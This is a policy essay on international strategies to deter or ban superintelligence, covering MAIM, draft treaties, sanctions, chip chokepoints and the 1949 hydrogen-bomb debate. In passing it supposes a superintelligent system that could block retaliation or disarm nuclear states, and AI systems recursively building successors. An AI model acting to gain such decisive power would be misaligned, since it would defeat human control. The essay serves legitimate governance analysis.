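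Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to build data centres far from cities and keep large stocks of chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. Inspections would help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Eventually AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, which would protect its other secrets. Governments would also agree not to fortify their data centres, an idea modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. They see the standoff as a temporary arrangement that gives states a reason to develop better verification.

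A government can make this threat without renouncing superintelligence itself. Under the same strategy, governments would also adopt AI-enabled weapons and make more advanced chips at home. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* urges Washington to warn that rival projects aiming for superintelligence "will provoke retaliation", and to expand its capacity for cyberattack. The article rejects a voluntary moratorium on the grounds that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

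Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that Hendrycks and colleagues do not clearly separate a prediction about what states will do from advice about what they should do. If the prediction is right, a government that declared a red line would only be clarifying an existing threat, but if it is wrong, the government would have to make the threat believable from scratch.

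### Why it is not like nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would survive long enough to destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, including an unmistakable red line, clear warning of an attack and near-certain retaliation, and find each one missing or doubtful in the case of AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, goes further and argues that MAIM reverses the Cold War logic, because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, while nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by doing so.

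| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it deters | Using a weapon that both sides have | Developing a system that nobody has |
| When the response comes | After an attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How visible a breach is | Sensors can detect a missile launch | Outsiders have to infer progress from chips, staff and intelligence reports |
| How fast a breach pays off | The damage is almost immediate, but retaliation cancels any gain | Estimates range from days to years after AI takes over AI research |
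| Whether the response survives the breach | Yes, because enough weapons survive a first strike | Perhaps not, if the new system can block it |
| What the response achieves | Near-certain devastation | Delay, or possibly the end of the project |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics are applying the wrong test. MAIM works by pre-emption, so it does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. The victim also does not need to know who sabotaged its project, since the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, and they hope it will hold for some years until states can agree on something more stable.

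The reply deals with part of the objection, but the comparison with Iran is flawed because China can threaten the American homeland with nuclear weapons and Iran could not. The threat also works only until one side builds superintelligence because, as Mazarr points out, that side can then prevent the other from attacking. A rival that took the threat seriously might therefore try to move faster and hide more of its work.

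### Seeing the breach in time

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AI systems designs its own successors without human researchers. They see it as the most likely way for a small lead to become overwhelming. This red line has an advantage over "superintelligence" itself because it is an activity that spies might detect before anyone has a finished system.

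But a state can approach full automation gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", since a rival could take many small steps without any of them seeming worth a war. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, given how much AI coding agents now contribute to AI engineering. It is hard to say which further step should bring sabotage.

David Abecassis develops this objection in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. The target state must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing the red line, and others must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The target must lose more than it gains by crossing the line, and it must care about those losses and gains.

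Abecassis considers the first three conditions the biggest weakness. AI tends to improve in general ways, so a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. Even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after training. A foreign intelligence service would know even less than the developers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but Abecassis thinks this is circular because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten ordinary data centres or unrelated assets until the rival let inspectors in, but the rival would have good reason to resist this blackmail.

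The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raises similar doubts in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts, at many laboratories at once, and at least a dozen laboratories in the United States work on frontier models. Watching them closely enough to judge their progress would also reveal how to copy it, so a government that discovered foreign spies could not tell whether they had come to monitor the work or steal it.

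Arnold describes two possible errors. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and start a needless conflict. Or they might miss a new design and respond too late. If missing a real breakthrough seems fatal, governments will tend to act on weak evidence, and their rivals will know it. The compliance inequality implies that such false alarms weaken deterrence too.

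Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that even without MAIM, frightened governments would spy on each other and misjudge what they saw. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

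The power grid is a weaker example than it seems, because a nationwide blackout would be obvious to everyone, even though the United States has left its response uncertain. With AI, a rival would be unsure how others would respond, and the others would be unsure whether anything had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines, such as "AGI", are too vague. Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Both are easier to see, but limiting them would also delay many of the benefits of AI.

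### Stopping a project or delaying it

Even well-timed sabotage might not end a project. Wildeford and Delaney note that a government can rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. Abecassis adds that developers track training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. An attack that delays a project by six months will stop it only if the attacker can repeat it every six months, against people who now expect it.

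In tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen about a race to superintelligence, the players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt development in a game, though he calls this a limited sample. Players also risk nothing by continuing, so they may be bolder than real leaders.

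A commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raised the related problem that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it might as well try. The only penalty for trying and failing is wasted money and effort, so if the prize is large, sabotage has to be almost certain to succeed to deter the state. Threatening attacks on other assets would raise the penalty, and Abecassis expects that MAIM would have to rely on this. MAIM would then be deterrence by punishment, with a much greater risk of war.

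Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can be useful even if a rival persists. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it fortified its sites and refused to talk, others would learn that its intentions were hostile. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to delay a rival, which could be valuable if governments used the time to negotiate, but it is a weaker claim than the original one that no power would dare to make the attempt.

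### Whether anyone would carry it out

Mazarr repeats the RAND commentary's main doubt about the threat's credibility, which is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. The commentary warns that the doctrine could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" if both sides took it seriously. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might not know that covert cyberattacks had compromised its systems, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win.

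A country threatened with sabotage can threaten retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Washington could encourage them to do so by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, while hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

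Retaliation is a poor defence against secret attacks, however, because the victim may not know whom to punish, as Mueller stresses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. That makes covert sabotage the most believable step on the ladder, but also the one most likely to cause only a delay. A government would be most afraid to order the attacks that might end a project.

Economists and political scientists have studied when fear of a rival's growing power leads to war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from gaining one. A later version for RAND, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*,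 reached the same conclusion. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies mainly on the kind of attack they considered less likely.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four factors in the RAND analysis: what kind of power shift a government expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The risk of an attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could also make war more likely. A declaration has the same problem, because persuading the world that superintelligence is a mortal threat makes a government's red line more believable but also gives other governments more reason to attack first.

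The RAND analysis recommends spreading out data centres, hardening them and building spares, so that an attack would achieve less. Mazarr agrees, and also wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favours resilience over trying to slow the race. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want data centres to stay exposed. A government cannot do both, and the choice depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come gradually and unevenly, without giving anyone a sudden chance to dominate, in which case leaving data centres exposed only invites attack. If it came suddenly, a frightened rival could not tolerate a fortified project.

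Without cases, this kind of argument can expose contradictions, such as needing inspections in order to demand them, but like the game models it cannot show what leaders believe. In Root's model of a one-off race between the United States and China, the model's payoffs make mutual sabotage the dominant outcome, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Mazarr sees little sign that either government is thinking in these terms. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of hype about military AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare for such operations. They also argue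 that attitudes will change as the danger becomes clearer, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

### Making the threat after renouncing superintelligence

A government that threatened foreign projects while pursuing its own superintelligence would seem to be protecting its lead. Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies suggests that rivals would be right to worry. A rival that complied would also be letting the state that had threatened it continue without competition. If that state renounced superintelligence and others believed it, much of this objection would disappear.

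A declaration could also make the threat easier to justify to other countries. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most governments see training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as self-defence against a state that is trying to dominate everyone else. That argument is much more convincing from a government that is not trying to do the same. Such a government would also have fewer projects for its rival to sabotage in return.

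A government that renounced only superintelligence would at first keep most of its means of disabling a rival's project. Spy satellites and missiles do not require superintelligence, and the government could still use other advanced AI, which increasingly helps with both cyberattacks and defences against them. But if the rival carried on, its defences would improve, and the renouncing government would have to act earlier and on weaker evidence. A government that gave up all frontier AI would fall behind sooner and might also lose the researchers best able to judge how close its rival was to superintelligence.

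A state that has promised not to build superintelligence might be more willing to try to stop a rival's project, because its only other options would be to break the promise or accept the result. Hendrycks and Khoja expect countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, to be especially tempted by preventive war if they lose hope of sabotaging or stealing their rivals' work. Renunciation would put a strong country in a similar position. Having fewer peaceful alternatives would help make its threat more believable, but would also make it more dangerous.

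Renouncing superintelligence while keeping other advanced AI would probably make the threat more credible, at least in the early years. The rival would still need an assurance that compliance would keep it safe. Patell and Guest criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for assuming that states cannot trust one another with superintelligence, without asking whether a state could earn some trust through restraint. Mazarr's mutual promise not to attack AI projects would rule out enforcing a red line if it covered every project. A narrower promise not to attack any project below the line would still allow enforcement, and it would give the rival something to lose by crossing the line.

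## Proposals to ban superintelligence at home and enforce the ban abroad

MAIM is meant to deter rivals without anyone renouncing superintelligence. Three other proposals combine a renunciation with a threat, and each is meant to establish in advance which conduct will bring a response. Leahy and Alfour set out ControlAI's version in April 2026. The most detailed is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025. Under the third, middle powers (countries with some international influence but no chance of winning an AI race) would make both superpowers stop. Leicht's critique of this plan, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes it to ControlAI and Conjecture, another AI safety organisation.

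| Proposal | Who moves first | What it bans | What triggers a response | The response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy and Alfour | Any country can ban ASI alone, but limits on inputs wait for a critical mass of members | ASI, with joint limits on its inputs later | Oversized data centres, too much automation, general-purpose AI in military command, or pursuit of ASI | Export controls, sanctions, tariffs or embargoes, and self-defence against pursuit of ASI |
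| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together | Large training runs and research that brings ASI closer | Forbidden training or research, or hidden chips, in any country | Diplomacy and sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort |
| Middle-power plan | Countries with a fifth of the world's GDP and population | Dangerous AI research outside a verification system | Staying outside, then crossing agreed lines | Trade limits, rising to economic isolation, with self-defence in extreme cases |

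### A ban on superintelligence alone

Leahy and Alfour favour a unilateral ban on ASI but not on its inputs. They oppose a ban on new American data centres partly because they think it would not work. Companies would instead spend the money on better algorithms, which could let existing data centres run more and more powerful systems, perhaps including ASI. Companies could also build data centres abroad.

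The first of these objections applies equally to a ban on ASI that does not restrict the inputs. If the United States outlawed only ASI, its companies could keep training larger models as long as none of them expected the next one to be superintelligent. Because developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, prosecutors would have to rely on what a company said it was trying to build, or wait until it had built ASI.

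Meanwhile, ASI would get easier to build. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years and about 400 in five. A government could keep its promise throughout, add to its stock of chips, and end up much closer to being able to break it.

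A ban on ASI alone would have some effect at home. Companies that openly pursue superintelligence would have to drop that goal and might lose investors and staff as a result, and legislators would have a law that they could tighten later. But the ban would do little to restrain a foreign rival. For that, Leahy and Alfour want an international agreement that also regulates the inputs. Alfour wrote in an online discussion that it is "quite unconceivable right now" for one country to take the lead alone.

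The agreement Leahy and Alfour propose would penalise much more than building ASI. They suggest export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain size, and sanctions, tariffs or embargoes on those that automate too much of their economy or put general-purpose AI in charge of military decisions. Outsiders could see some of this conduct long before anyone had built ASI. But Leahy and Alfour give no figures for the limits on data centre size or automation, and the United States, with its enormous data centres, might be the first country to exceed the size limit.

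### Waiting for enough members

Leahy and Alfour want the agreement to take effect only once a "critical mass" of countries has joined. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an unconditional promise to stop left a country worse off than racing, whatever its rival did. Under a conditional agreement, neither country has to stop until both have signed. If both sign, they stop and each gets 3. If either refuses, both race and each gets 2. The payoffs are the same as before, but signing is now never worse than refusing.

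Once the agreement takes effect, countries are again tempted to cheat, since one that secretly continues can get 4, the payoff for racing alone, instead of 3. Conditional entry therefore solves the problem of who goes first but doesn't help catch cheats. It also protects a country only if the agreement cannot start without the rival it fears. For example, a critical mass that did not include China would do little to reassure an American government.

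Scher and colleagues propose an agreement run by an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. They set no entry threshold, but the agreement could hardly start without those two countries. Even a deal between the two would not last without enforcement elsewhere, because Scher and colleagues expect the next closest competitor to catch up within a couple of years.

### The treaty led by the United States and China

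The MIRI draft limits computing power from the start. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of models that predate the agreement has its own limit of 10^23. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Members would have 120 days to move any larger group of chips into a declared and monitored facility.

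These limits are deliberately strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by then 50 to 100 models had used more than 10^24. Companies could keep running these models but could not train successors on the same scale. The draft also bans research into more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without this ban the limits would become less effective over time. If algorithms have kept improving at the usual rate, a training run of 10^24 operations in December 2026 can achieve what took about three times as many when the draft appeared.

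Countries that stay outside would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and members would need permission to sell them even ordinary advanced chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would add import bans on AI services from non-members, partly so that companies there could not undercut those that follow the rules. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, and poorer countries would get technical help and access to the coalition's computing clusters. Scher has compared this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear power, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

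A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. This makes the promise to stop much harder to reverse than a law or a speech. But countries keep their chips while they remain members, so one that ignored the rules might be able to move quickly toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would take a decade or more if the chips and factories were destroyed, but they rejected that option because of what the world would lose.

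Other countries might object to how much power the draft gives Washington and Beijing. The Executive Council can amend the treaty by itself, so a smaller member could be bound by terms it never accepted. Rendall and colleagues ask whether states would accept the monitoring that a ban on ASI requires. They note that plans for an international AI agency or monopoly face some of the same obstacles as the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

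Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and they sketch a gradual route to it. First, the American and Chinese heads of state would jointly promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. This declaration would not renounce superintelligence. The two countries would start sharing information about chips and large AI projects, and only then negotiate the training ban. A declaration against superintelligence at the outset would skip the stages meant to make it believable.

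### Why the draft spells out the threat

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open question whether states should write red lines and deterrence into agreements. The MIRI draft, which Barnett and Scher helped write, does so in Article XII. Any member may act against any country, inside or outside the agreement, on credible evidence that that country is building ASI or is about to try. The permitted "Protective Actions" include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

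Similar treaties usually leave such threats implicit. Scher and colleagues spell theirs out because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows the consequences. They want to deter even a government that wrongly believes it would benefit from ASI. Putting the threat in writing also lets them limit how countries carry it out. A country that takes a Protective Action must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and it must stop once the danger has passed. In return, other members promise not to retaliate.

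The restrictions seem more valuable than the clarity. They let a country know how to avoid an attack and how to end one, an assurance that threats often lack. But writing a threat down does not make it much more believable if carrying it out could start a nuclear war. A nuclear-armed member might well break its promise not to retaliate if its data centres had just been bombed.

The legal basis is also weak. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", but a training run is not obviously an armed attack. Members could agree to treat it as one, but their agreement would not bind a country that never joined.

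### Pressure from middle powers

The ControlAI and Conjecture plan is for a world in which neither superpower wants to stop. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the same team, argues that a middle power cannot compete in the race or stop it alone. It may therefore ally with one superpower and hope that its patron wins, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". Even if the patron won and kept control of its ASI, the ally would have no protection against it. The plan offers these countries a way to act together:

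1. Countries sign an agreement that takes effect once its members have at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. They also accept a verification system, which could be the one in the MIRI draft.
2. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them.
3. If a non-member crosses agreed lines in AI research, members tighten export controls, then move to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. They act together so that any retaliation falls on all of them.
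4. In extreme cases, they treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to defend themselves.
5. As the coalition grows, each superpower gains a reason to join, since doing so would leave its rival isolated.

The entry threshold is based on GDP and population, which are poor measures of power over AI, so a coalition could take effect without much of that power. On rough current figures, the European Union and India could meet the threshold together, with about 21 percent of world GDP and 23 percent of the population. They would control some essential chipmaking equipment, but not the leading chip factory or most of the memory supply. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain have far more influence over the supply of chips, but they could not start a coalition by themselves because they have only about 15 percent of world GDP and less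 than 5 percent of the population.

When the plan appeared online, one commenter objected that leaders who expected ASI within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. Amadori, who co-wrote the plan, said the objection was reasonable and was why the plan includes self-defence. Economic penalties might at least slow the superpowers down while middle powers became more serious about military deterrence. But most middle powers have no nuclear weapons, and those that do would struggle to define a red line precise enough to justify using them.

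The commenter also warned that the United States could pressure members one at a time until some left. Amadori called this a good point that there had not been time to address in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. But leaders would still have to believe that even a successful American ASI would end their country's independence. A government that believed this would be hard to bribe, but few seem to believe it yet. Heavy penalties for leaving would also give cautious governments a reason not to join.

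Leicht considers the plan accurate about what stopping the superpowers would take, but thinks this makes it impossible to persuade countries to adopt it, because it gives them no way out and any country that defected would gain greatly. Washington can already offer such rewards. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates gave up its hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to use their leverage in nearly the opposite way to the plan, by helping the United States beat China while it still needs them.

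Trade disputes suggest how a coalition might break up. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Failure of Middle Power Concerts* describes the targets of President Trump's tariffs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, since they might force a change of policy by resisting together but each can gain from a separate deal. World Geostrategic Insights' *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure* says this happened in early 2025, when Japan proposed a joint response to tariffs on cars and steel but South Korea quietly opened its own talks. This is one commentator's account. Superintelligence is a much greater threat than a tariff, which might give countries more reason to stay united, but resisting it would also demand much more of them.

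### Who can withhold what

Sanctions against an AI project are strongest when the target cannot replace what it loses. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, by ETO, a group that maps technology supply chains, shows that the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea dominate the supply of many inputs to advanced chips. ABI Research's *Even with Government Support, Processor Supply Chain Rebalancing Will Face Considerable "Bottlenecks"* and the MIRI Technical Governance Team name many of the companies in this supply chain. The newsletter *The Countries Behind AI's Chokepoints* adds the main suppliers of design software.

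| Country | What its companies supply |
|---|---|
| United States | Most AI chip designs (Nvidia), design software (Synopsys, Cadence), chipmaking tools (Lam Research, KLA) and some memory (Micron) |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of almost all the most advanced processors (TSMC) |
| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung) |
| Netherlands | The only extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits (ASML) |
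| Germany | Lenses for those machines (Zeiss) |
| Japan | Chipmaking tools (Tokyo Electron) and materials |
| China | A less advanced domestic supply chain, including chips from Huawei and SMIC |

A coalition without either superpower could therefore withhold Taiwanese manufacturing, Korean memory, Dutch machines and Japanese materials. This would hurt the United States more than China, because China already faces many of these restrictions. According to Lightsource's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*, China has gone without EUV machines since 2019 and without the better machines of the previous generation since 2023. It is building its own replacements, while American AI companies still depend on TSMC for most of their chips.

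But the coalition would be exposed to American retaliation. TSMC and Samsung need American software and tools, and ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for military protection, and Taiwan depends on its support. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal". Withholding supplies would also work slowly, because data centres keep running on the chips they already have, and either superpower might replace the missing suppliers within several years.

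Middle powers could also restrict access to their markets. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, proposes that a country's access to global markets should depend on whether its AI regulations pass an international audit. Any country with a large market could help enforce this, whether or not it makes chips. However, the penalty would mainly be lost revenue, and a government that saw ASI as a matter of survival could cover the loss.

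If the United States joined without China, the coalition could deny other countries almost everything in the table and cut their banks off from the dollar, but China would still have its own supply chain. If China joined too, almost no other country could build advanced AI chips. Sanctions would then be strongest, but their only targets would be the countries least likely to build ASI first.

### A ladder of responses to one suspected breach

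The following example is based on Articles X to XII of the draft MIRI agreement. Suppose the agreement is in force and American analysts suspect that a member outside the Executive Council is hiding 5,000 H100s in an undeclared building.

| Step | Response | Deadline in the draft | How the suspect could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | The United States asks for an explanation | Acknowledgement in 36 hours and an answer within 5 days | Give a convincing explanation |
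| 2. Inspection | Inspectors enter the site, and officials may search vehicles leaving it | Access within 24 hours of the Council's decision | Show that there are no hidden chips |
| 3. Finding of a breach | The Council orders closer monitoring or the surrender of the chips | None | Hand over the chips |
| 4. Economic penalties | Members stop chip sales, restrict trade, freeze assets and refuse visas | None | Not stated |
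| 5. Sabotage | A member disrupts the project by cyberattack | None | Stop the project and let the coalition confirm it |
| 6. Force | A member seizes or destroys the chips | None | Surrender or destroy the chips under supervision |

The first steps are fast by the standards of arms control. The MIRI draft allows five days for an explanation, half as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention. But under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 5,000 H100s could pass 10^24 operations in a little over two days, before the explanation was due. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips nearly eight months. The low threshold therefore gives other countries time to respond, provided that the danger lies far above it. Economic penalties that took several years to work would still come too late.

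The draft says when sabotage and force must stop, but gives no conditions for lifting sanctions, so rivals have no clear assurance that sanctions would end if they complied. Listing those conditions in advance too would easily fix this.

A country that never joined would have no duty to accept inspectors, so the ladder would effectively begin at the fourth step. It would also already have lost access to the coalition's chips for staying outside, so members would have less to threaten it with if it started building ASI.

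If the suspect were the United States or China, the second and third steps might be blocked. The Executive Council acts only by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the rules. The other country could still impose its own sanctions, and Article XII lets it use sabotage or force without a vote. Enforcement against the two countries most able to build superintelligence would then look much like MAIM, although both would at least have agreed in advance where the line was.

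## Historical cases of states renouncing a weapon first

No treaty can easily force the United States or China to stop, so any plan to halt superintelligence depends on one of them holding back partly because the other has done so. Governments have faced similar choices about weapons. In 1949, scientists advised the American government to renounce the hydrogen bomb before anyone had built one. In 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons while the Soviet Union still had them. From the 1950s to the 1990s, nuclear powers repeatedly stopped testing and waited to see whether their rivals would do the same.

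### The proposal to renounce the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable, according to the historian David Holloway in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. Some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building the "Super", a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to ignite a fusion reaction. They expected it to be up to a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

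The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present at its meeting on 29 and 30 October agreed, although they gave an energetic programme a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Their main objection was that nothing limited how large a hydrogen bomb could be, so using one would mean killing civilians on a vast scale. Six members wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it. They hoped that the United States could lead by example, and they did not think an American programme would deter a Soviet one. They argued that if the Soviet Union built the bomb and used it, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs.

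In a separate annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to tell the world that developing a hydrogen bomb was wrong, and to invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to build one. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test without sending inspectors, and noted that American atomic bombs provided the means to retaliate for "the production or use" of a hydrogen bomb. The annex is probably the closest historical parallel to a declaration against superintelligence, because it combined a renunciation with an implied threat against any country that merely built the weapon.

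The committee proposed to give up little else. It wanted more uranium and plutonium, more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and tests of "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion makes an atomic explosion more efficient. Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of America's two nuclear weapons laboratories, wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the work on boosting would very probably have led to the hydrogen bomb eventually. A promise to renounce superintelligence while continuing to build other advanced AI has a similar weakness, because the permitted work could lead to superintelligence.

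The public knew almost nothing about this argument. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed it in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. The five commissioners split three to two against the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that American restraint would not stop anyone else, and that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. Secretary of State Dean Acheson, one of three officials President Truman asked for advice, could not understand why the Soviet Union would follow an American example. Bundy found that Oppenheimer and his colleague James Conant never gave a solid reason to expect that it would. The three officials brought Truman their recommendation in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They all nodded, and he said that in that case he had no choice.

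On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for the international control of atomic energy, according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). Nobody had asked the Soviet government whether it would join a pledge, so the case cannot show how Moscow would have responded. People have argued since then about what might have happened.

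### Whether waiting would have been safe

| Date | Country | What it tested | Explosive power (TNT equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first full hydrogen device | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", a very large atomic bomb without fusion | 0.5 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | An intermediate design that used some fusion | 0.4 megatons |
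| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a design that aircraft could readily carry | 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | Its first full hydrogen bomb | 1.6 megatons |

The Soviet Union first tested a design like Mike three years after the United States did, as *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out. Supporters of Truman's decision often measured the lag from Mike to the Soviet test of August 1953, a gap of only nine months, which implied that the United States had started just in time. But the device tested in 1953 was probably less powerful than King, which contained no fusion fuel.

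York used these dates to work out what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had not. He assumed that the 1953 test would have shocked Washington into a crash programme. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to Mike, so one that began in August 1953 would have produced a similar test by April 1956. York thought that better computers and continued research on boosting might have brought this forward to September 1955. Even in his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would have been ahead by about five months, which would have mattered little because it usually takes years to turn a successful test into a large number of weapons.

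York thought it more likely that the Soviet Union would have tested its first full hydrogen bomb in 1957 or 1958, after the United States. Mike showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and without it they would have had less reason to look for one. There is some evidence for this. A month after Mike, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet programme, ordered his scientists to make every effort to finish their own device. York also suggested that Mike's fallout might have contained clues to its design, but Soviet equipment was probably not good enough to detect them.

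York put the chance of a lasting agreement at well below even, and his argument does not show that Moscow would have held back. He thought the small chance was worth taking because the United States had enough atomic bombs to protect itself if the attempt failed. Bundy found the argument convincing on technical but not political grounds, since any president who had stayed out of the race and then seen a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage at home.

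A state that renounced superintelligence would need a fallback as good as those atomic bombs. Its nuclear weapons would serve if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. But if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, a five-month lag might be too long.

### What Moscow would have done

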